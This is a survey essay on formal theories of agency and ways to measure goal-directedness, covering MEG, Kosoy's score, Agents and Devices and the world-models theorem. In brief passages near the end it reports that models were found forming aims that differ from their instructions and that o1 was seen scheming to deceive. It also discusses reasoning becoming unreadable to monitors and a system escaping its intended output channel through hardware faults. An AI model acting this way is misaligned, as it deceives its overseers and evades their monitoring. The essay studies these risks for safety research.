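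The first mathematical candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation appeared in 2013, according to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*. Researchers then spent years attacking and repairing such schemes, many of which relied on new assumptions that turned out to be false. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) gave a construction based on four well-studied assumptions, which they later reduced to three. The construction isn't yet practical, and a quantum computer could break it.

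Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports stating a criterion first. Researchers worked towards the weaker condition for almost two decades, and the successful construction meets it. They also had no successful informal approach to copy. Jain and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest for practical ways of hiding how programs work, people broke all 97 entries before the contest ended. But when Barak and colleagues wrote the condition down, they didn't know whether anyone could meet it or how useful it would be.

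### When the proof is right and the attack still works

A security proof covers only the attackers that its definition describes. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticised the field for relying too heavily on such proofs. They argue in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to security and can be misleading. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they found surprising uncertainty about which definitions were right, and say that even elegant ones "fail to take into account many types of attacks". The journal published the 2013 paper despite very unfavourable reports from both referees.

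Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attack of this kind can reveal a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. A proof about an attacker who sees only messages and their encrypted versions may be correct, but it doesn't cover one who can also measure these times. Other definitions consider an attack on only one user. Finding a particular person's 80-bit key takes up to 2^80 guesses. But if an attacker can check each guess against a million users' keys at once and needs to find only one, about 2^60 guesses may be enough.

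Defenders of security proofs can reply that exact definitions make these omissions easier to find and correct. Cryptographers have since written definitions for attackers who learn part of a key or other information from the machine, although Koblitz and Menezes criticise some of these too. The contest results also suggest that people do worse without proofs. These are reasonable arguments for using definitions, but meeting a definition isn't enough reason to trust a system. People still have to attack the real system and look for what the definition left out.

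### How far the comparison with agency goes

Kosoy's comparison is strongest on the form of a guarantee. The logical induction criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, just as semantic security covers every efficient attacker and a regret bound covers every environment in a class. A theorist can therefore prove something about an unlimited variety of threats without listing them, so Byrnes's suspicion that this is too easy is not a good objection by itself.

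The aims are less similar. Cryptographers revised their definitions several times, but they could usually agree when a scheme had failed. For example, a scheme has not kept a message secret if an eavesdropper can tell whether the message is "buy" or "sell". Some failures of agents are equally clear, such as when a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from ever trying the better arm. But when two agents can read each other's source code and play a single game, researchers disagree about what a rational agent should do. They can't use that game to correct a definition until they agree on the right answer.

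Cryptographers also have less of the world to model. They design the procedures at both ends and need to describe what an attacker can see and do between them, but the content of the messages hardly matters. A theory of agency has to cover whatever the agent acts on, which may include people and other agents. Such a theory can also have the same kind of gap as a proof that ignores timing. Kosoy's guarantees concern what an AI system sends through its intended output, but a system might also affect the world by exploiting a fault in the computer that runs it. She has suggested that running the system on encrypted data, as in Gentry's work, could prevent this in principle, though at present it would be extremely slow.

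The biggest difference is how well people can test the assumptions. Anyone can try to factor large numbers, and decades of failed attempts are evidence that it is hard. When the assumptions behind early obfuscation schemes failed, researchers could replace those assumptions before anyone depended on the schemes. Kosoy's result on delegation assumes an adviser who avoids traps, and an adviser's past decisions are much weaker evidence for that assumption. If it is false, people may find out only after doing permanent harm.

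Hard problems are also useful to cryptographers but an obstacle for people who design agents. One of the three assumptions behind the obfuscation result is that a relative of the noisy parity problem is hard, and cryptographers can look for problems that are useful because they are hard. An agent that has to solve such a problem to do well will struggle, so its designers need the world to be easy enough for some feasible program to learn.

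### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists start with something cryptographers don't have, a working system that nobody designed. David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines, argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding such a system requires answers at three levels. He illustrated them with a cash register:

| Level | What a theory explains | Cash register | Agent with two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
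| Computational theory | What the system computes, and why | Addition, because it gives a fair total | Choices that bring average regret to zero, because it doesn't know which arm is better |
| Representation and algorithm | How it does this | Decimal digits, carrying tens | Posterior sampling with stored probabilities |
| Implementation | What physically carries it out | Gears or a chip | A processor |

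Marr explained why a cash register uses addition by starting from what people expect of a shop. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them in two groups, and returning an item should cancel its price. In Marr's view, these rules define addition, and people can state them without knowing how the register works. He thought that studying only nerve cells to understand vision was like studying only feathers to understand how birds fly, because people first need to know what problem the system solves.

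Marr and Tomaso Poggio used this approach in 1976 to produce an algorithm for depth perception. Each eye sees a slightly different image, and the distance between matching points reveals their depth. But a dot in one image may have many possible matches in the other. Marr and Poggio used two facts about the world: a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and depth usually changes gradually across a surface. In their algorithm, neighbouring possible matches at similar depths strengthen each other, and rival matches for the same dot weaken each other. After several rounds, one consistent set of matches remains.

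This supports putting theory first, but it also shows how much the method depends on knowing useful facts about the environment. A theorist who considers every computable environment has no such facts to use. Marr also allowed in 1977 that some problems may have no neat top-level theory, because the simplest description of some systems might be the interaction of their many processes. He gave protein folding as a possible example. If intelligence is like this, even a careful search for a short criterion of rational agency will fail.

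### The view that the levels constrain one another

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski objected in 1988 that there are far too many possible algorithms to find the ones the brain uses without studying the brain. Discoveries about nerve cells can also change scientists' view of what the brain is computing.

A nerve cell, for example, needs a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. That leaves time for roughly 100 steps in sequence, although many cells can work at each step. Any theory that requires thousands of sequential steps must be wrong about how people recognise objects. If every algorithm for the proposed task needs that many steps, the theory is also wrong about what task people are performing.

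For agency, this view implies that theorists should revise their criteria as they learn what algorithms can do. The continuity requirement in logical induction, for example, was shaped this way. The view is harder to apply to future AI systems, because agent theorists don't have one fixed kind of system to study, as psychologists do with the brain. A theorist who relies too closely on today's algorithms may produce a criterion that makes no sense for later ones.

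### Theories of mind must be tractable

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that a theory at Marr's top level, a theory of what minds compute, can be right only if minds could compute it with realistic resources. Fitting people's behaviour in a few small experiments is not enough.

According to one theory, people decide which beliefs to accept by making the whole set as coherent as possible. In its general form, this theory fails the test. Some pairs of beliefs support each other and others conflict, and the mind is supposed to find the choice that respects as many of these connections as possible. With 60 beliefs, there are about 10^18 ways to accept or reject them, and checking a billion a second would take about 37 years. A better method might be faster in many cases, but the problem is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless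 P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Some psychologists reply that the mind finds approximate answers. Van Rooij and her colleagues have shown that this often doesn't rescue a theory, because even a good approximation can be intractable to compute. And if the mind reliably computes something easier, a theory of what it computes should describe that instead.

Van Rooij prefers to look for features of everyday problems that keep them manageable. Suppose a method takes 2^k × n² steps for n beliefs with k conflicts among them. With 1,000 beliefs and ten conflicts, it takes about a billion steps, which is feasible for a computer. A method that took 2^n steps would need 2^1,000, which no computer could ever finish. Van Rooij therefore allows running times that grow very quickly with some feature of a problem, if that feature is small in the situations people face. A theory then has to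 include this restriction, and psychologists can check whether it holds.

This constraint favours a position between the two sides of the dispute over agency. A theorist can apply it before having an algorithm, as with the hardness results for learning and planning. But a criterion that fails it needs changing, however reasonable that criterion looks. Kosoy's decision to include computational limits from the beginning fits this position well, as does bounded optimality.

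The test is more decisive for psychologists than for agent theorists. People do form beliefs and make plans, so a theory that implies they solve an intractable problem must be wrong somewhere. Agent theorists have no existing system that shows their ideal of rational agency is attainable. If a regret criterion turns out to be intractable for a broad class of environments, they must either accept more regret or consider fewer environments, and human minds show only that some useful compromise exists.

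## Measuring goal-directedness in systems that already exist

Agent theorists can at least observe and experiment on capable AI systems. This might help them work out what the criterion should be for having a goal, as opposed to pursuing a given goal well. To learn from these systems, researchers need a measure that distinguishes between them, but the simplest definition gives the same result for every system.

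### Every behaviour is optimal for some goal

That definition counts a system as goal-directed if it maximises some utility function, but Shah pointed out that every system does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair a system with an imagined environment that sends it observations and produces a success signal that the system can't see. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. They prove that for every deterministic policy, there is an environment in which only that policy is optimal.

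Suppose a device is jammed so that it always pulls the left lever. In one possible environment, each pull of the left lever brings success with probability 1/2, but a single pull of the right lever ends all chance of success. The jammed device eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that first pulls right in round 4 has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 7/8. Pulling right in any other round also lowers the probability of success, so always pulling left is the only optimal policy. This environment works like the dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI from trying the better arm, except that here an observer attributes the strange belief about the right lever to the device.

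A policy that involves randomness can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. But every policy is optimal for a trivial goal that all policies achieve equally often, so optimality alone can't separate agents from everything else. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find it useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. But their theory has no way to rank such explanations, and they suspect that a ranking will have to be based on limits on memory and computing.

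### Agents and devices

Several attempts to rank explanations start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking this stance is justified when it helps people predict what the system will do. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. But for a network that plays Go well, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

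Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" explanation states directly how a system responds to its inputs. An "agent" explanation states a goal, and derives the responses from what would best achieve it. If an observer starts by giving each type of explanation probability one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

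where M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations, and M_device is the same average over the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent explanation, the triangle is heading for a particular balloon but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Each device explanation is a table that gives the triangle's next move based on its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are about 10^14 such tables, even without allowing for mistakes.

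Suppose the triangle moves right ten times across empty cells towards the red balloon, and the other balloons lie in other directions. An observer who knew that red was the goal, but not how often the triangle made mistakes, would give this path a probability of 1/11. Since red is only one of four possible goals, M_agent is about 1/44, or 0.023. Under the device explanations, the observer has to learn from scratch which of four moves the triangle makes in this situation, so M_device is about 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87 percent. In the experiments, the triangle seemed more like an agent when it went straight to a particular place and more like a device when it ran in circles.

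This avoids the degeneracy problem because the observer considers only four goals, none of them contrived. For real systems, somebody has to choose a much larger set. Orseau and colleagues suggest including every program as a possible device and giving shorter programs more weight. But one of those programs can work out what an agent with any given goal would do, so a device explanation never needs to be much longer than an agent one. They could penalise slow programs to prevent this, but the penalty wouldn't count the planning in agent explanations, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. Their remedy is to double the penalty on the length of a goal's description, which is reasonable but rather arbitrary. The title of their paper calls the definition "relative", and whether a system counts as an agent does depend on what the observer assumes.

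### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy proposed a definition that compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it. Her score for a policy, which she calls goal-directed intelligence, is

g = cost of the cheapest policy that does at least as well − cost of the beliefs − cost of the goal

for whichever beliefs and goal give the highest result. The costs are in bits. They cover the length of a program and also the time and memory it uses, with time on a logarithmic scale, so that searching through every string of n bits costs about as much as storing n bits.

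Suppose a goal and some beliefs take 500 bits to describe, and the shortest program that does as well as the system takes 2,000 bits. Then the system scores at least 1,500. If an observer instead proposes the contrived goal "do exactly what this program does", describing the goal means describing the program, which takes about 2,000 bits, so the score is about zero. The jammed lever gets a very low score whatever goal the observer proposes, because a program that always pulls left takes almost no bits to describe.

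Kosoy's definition works with or without counting computing resources, although she first thought it had to count them. She reasoned that with unlimited computing, "find the policy that best achieves this goal" is a short program, hardly longer than the goal and beliefs, so every policy would seem to score about zero. But the universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses, is uncomputable, so no program can find the best policy under it. A perfect score in the version that doesn't count resources requires an uncomputable policy, as maximal universal intelligence does. But changing the universal machine changes Kosoy's score by no more than a constant, whereas it can completely change universal intelligence.

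Kosoy's score measures skill as well as purpose. A beginner who loses every game of chess gets almost no credit for trying to win, because a program that plays random legal moves does as well. The score is also hard to use, and Kosoy listed how much computation it requires as an open problem. She also conjectured that if two different goals both gave a system a high enough score, acting on one would also serve the other. She came to think her formal statement of this conjecture was false, though another version might be true.

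### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which researchers can compute at least for small problems. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

To make predictions, they use a family of model agents that pursue the goal with different levels of competence. For a single decision, a model agent π_β picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). It acts at random when β is 0, nearly always picks the best action when β is large, and tries to do badly when β is negative. Apart from achieving a certain average utility, each model agent is as random as possible, so it adds no other assumptions about the system. The score of a policy π is

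MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(action | observation) − ln(1/number of actions)]

The sum covers all of the system's decisions, and the average is over what happens when the system follows π.

Their example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then runs one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model agent does the same, which requires β = ln 2. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. The same calculation gives scores for other mice:

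| Behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always runs towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Runs towards it 80 percent of the time | 0.19 |
| Runs at random | 0 |
| Always runs away from it | 0.69 |
| Always runs left, with the cheese equally often on either side | 0 |
| Always runs left, with the cheese always on the left | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this could make such scores negative. The last two rows are more worrying because the mouse does the same thing in both. If the cheese is always on the left, nobody can tell whether the mouse wants cheese or just always runs left. The device jammed on the better arm gets the maximum score for the same reason.

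If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. If these functions can depend on the system's own actions, the degeneracy problem returns, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using functions of the resulting states of the world.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to get from one end of the top row to the other without falling off the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They scored each policy for the environment's actual reward, and then trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best explained the policy:

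| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10 percent exploration | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30 percent exploration | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50 percent exploration | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90 percent exploration | 0.008 | 0.091 |

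As expected, scores fell almost to zero as the agent acted more randomly. They also mostly fell as the goal became easier to reach (the rise from 16.8 to 18.9 is an exception), because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal than the real one explained better. The search doesn't always find the best goal, which may be why the goal it found in the first row scored 34.3, below the actual reward's 37.8.

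These results show that the measure gives sensible values in a tiny world. Researchers can use it only if they can run different policies in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that computing it may be intractable for large problems.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MEG concern odd cases, such as a mouse in a grid without cheese or one that will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs. Random behaviour is as good as any other in these cases, so they worry that MEG can't distinguish pursuing a goal from wandering about. MEG gives every policy a score of zero here, as it does whenever a system can't affect the outcome. This seems right, because such behaviour isn't evidence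 for or against a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that such problems would be easy to fix.

A stronger objection is that behaviour doesn't settle how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Each goal predicts the same run. An observer could separate some of them by replacing the cheese with something else that is yellow, but there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested. In a small example from the CliffWorld results, the agent's reward covered four squares, but its behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only the nearest ones.

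Other agents make measurement harder still. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may bluff by running away from it. To interpret this behaviour, an observer must consider what each mouse expects the other to do. The known methods for solving such games take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows.

Researchers could look for goals inside a system instead. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from the internal activity of neural networks, using example networks trained with sparse or frequent rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that classifiers given a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying which task it had learned. This is weak evidence about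 AI agents, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and reading a network's raw weights is a much cruder method than studying its activity while it runs.

No published reply to these objections stands out, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* already accepts part of them. It recommends treating a score as evidence from a particular set of variables, and warns that a low score may only mean that researchers measured the wrong ones. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to the view that the measures are useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. A measure that depends on an observer's choices can still be exact once those choices are made, as regret is once someone has chosen a comparison class. But safety researchers want to find goals that nobody thought of, and scoring the goals they did think of may not reveal them.

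Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. This would avoid some of the mathematics, but researchers would still have to specify what counts as persistence and which goal the agent is pursuing.

### Tests for language models

Language models are the most capable systems available to study, but MEG suits them badly. A model's actions are the words it writes. If the utility function can depend on those words, almost any consistent model is perfectly goal-directed, so MacDermott and colleagues say the score would reveal little. Researchers would need a utility function that depends on something else the model affects, such as the files on a computer.

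In 2025 Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper, proposed a different test with Shah and other colleagues. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as measuring how willing a model is to use the abilities it has. Researchers first estimate these abilities in controlled settings. They then calculate how well a model with those abilities could do on a larger task, and compare this with how well the model actually does.

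Suppose a task has two steps, and a model tested on each step separately gets the first right 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. If it used both abilities fully, and its errors were unrelated, it would complete the task 72 percent of the time. If it completes the task only 36 percent of the time, it is achieving half of what it could. A weaker model that also completes the task 36 percent of the time, but could do no better, would count as fully goal-directed. This fits the intuition about the chess beginner, who plays badly but is trying. Capable systems have also influenced the criterion, because the distinction between ability and effort matters much more for a model that can do a task and sometimes doesn't. The test covers only goals that the researchers give the model, so it can't find goals the model has acquired in some other way.

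Other researchers have looked for such goals by reading what models write while they reason, and have found models forming aims that differ from their instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard think this method depends too much on human judgement and may not show what would happen outside the experiment. Demski raised a further problem in *o1 is a bad idea*, named after an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such training rewards any pattern of words that leads to better answers, even if the words no longer mean what they appear to mean. Some who replied thought developers could keep the reasoning readable with enough effort. If they don't, reading it will become a less reliable way to discover a model's goals.

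### A theorem about every capable agent

The best recent evidence that a criterion can be useful without an algorithm is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It shows that an agent that is reliable enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned how its environment works. Anyone who can see what the agent would do for different goals can recover this knowledge. The proof doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent, and doesn't assume that it is rational in any other sense.

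They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that the chances of moving from one state to another never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Finally, they assume that the agent takes a goal as an instruction and chooses its actions without randomness.

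Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then take this action, then eventually reach that state", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. This is another form of regret bound. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

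Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to recover this probability from an agent's choices. The observer asks the agent to make the door open either at most k times or more than k times in 100 presses, and to show by its first action which result it is aiming for. If k is 10, a good agent aims for more than 10, and if k is 50, it aims for at most 50. By trying different values of k, the observer finds that the agent changes its choice at around 30, which suggests a probability of about 0.3. The estimate is not exact because the agent may choose wrongly when the two results are about equally likely.

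If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The bound depends on the agent's reliability, the length of the goals and how likely the result is:

| True probability P | Steps n | Permitted shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | about 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.1 | about 0.011 |
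| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | about 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | about 0.021 |

Even an unreliable agent must know its environment well if it can pursue long enough goals. But the error in the last row is twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful probabilities from such an agent, even if it is optimal. In a game with two arms, for instance, such an agent always pulls the better arm, so its choices show which arm is better, but not whether the reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1.

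In experiments, a related method recovered accurate models even from agents that fell far short of the theorem's requirements. The average error decreased as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, at about the rate the theory suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that are less general, see only part of their environment, or choose at random.

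The result also helps to explain why measuring goals is so difficult:

| What an observer knows | What the observer can work out |
|---|---|
| The environment and the goal | A good policy, by planning |
| The policy and the environment | Goals that would explain the policy, usually several |
| The policy for many different goals | A model of the environment |
| One policy and nothing else | Very little, because every policy is optimal for something |

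Richens and colleagues can draw a strong conclusion because they consider what an agent would do for many different goals. The jammed lever can't meet their criterion, since it does the same thing whatever goal it is given.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan, or where in a neural network the model would be. It also concerns goals that people give an agent and doesn't show whether the agent has any of its own. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, and the theorem doesn't show that capable agents contain one of those.

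The proof assumes that an agent performs well and derives something about what the agent knows. This doesn't require an algorithm, but the theorem neither shows how to build such an agent nor guarantees that a particular one will perform well. It therefore doesn't affect the critics' claim that a performance guarantee requires a known procedure. But theorists can use a criterion alone to learn something about systems they don't understand, and Rice and Manheim regarded this kind of theory as the harder kind to produce.

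### What recent progress implies

AI agents now carry out long tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that even agents built without an explicit world model can handle a wide range of tasks and environments. No theorem guaranteed this in advance. The theory of Richens and colleagues would apply only if the agents met its conditions, which include working in a small world with fixed rules where every mistake is reversible, and neither a web browser nor an office full of people is such a world.

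People who prefer to start with algorithms can fairly say that developers made this progress without a formal account of rational agency. Demski, who has worked on such an account for years, concedes a good deal to them. He explains in his post that MIRI's researchers wanted to formalise human values because only formal systems can have meaningful guarantees. This seemed to require formalising nearly every human concept. Language models then learned those concepts from text well enough for much useful work. For example, if someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't suggest killing everything that could get cancer.

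A reader asked how this fitted with MIRI's position that advanced AI would understand what people meant but wouldn't care. Demski replied that he would have expected it to be harder to build a system that both interprets requests correctly and cares about them as much as GPT-4 does. He thought that progress in language models favoured Christiano over Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in some of their debates, though he would have to think harder about which ones. He didn't think this made AI safety easy or solved, only easier than he had expected at that level of capability. He was less confident about o1 because he thought it could be seen scheming to deceive.

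His concession is important because it goes against his research programme, but it concerns models from 2023 and 2024. It is evidence that developers can give a system useful versions of human concepts without defining them, but not that these versions will remain reliable when a much more capable system searches for ways to satisfy them. Demski himself warns against optimising such "rough mimics" of human values, since small changes to an input can still make a model misclassify something any person would recognise.

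Building capable systems has also done little so far to clarify what it means to have a goal. Orseau and colleagues published their measure in 2018, before modern language models, and MEG comes from earlier work on inferring goals from behaviour. The test of whether a model uses its abilities is more clearly a response to new systems, but it works only for goals that people have already specified.

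Supporters of starting with theory can reply that success without a formal criterion doesn't show that an agent is safe. An agent that completes thousands of tasks has shown only that it does what people want in the situations they have tried. Many different goals could explain the same record, and they may lead to very different actions when the situation changes. For example, a mouse that always runs left appears to be seeking the cheese on the left until someone moves the cheese.
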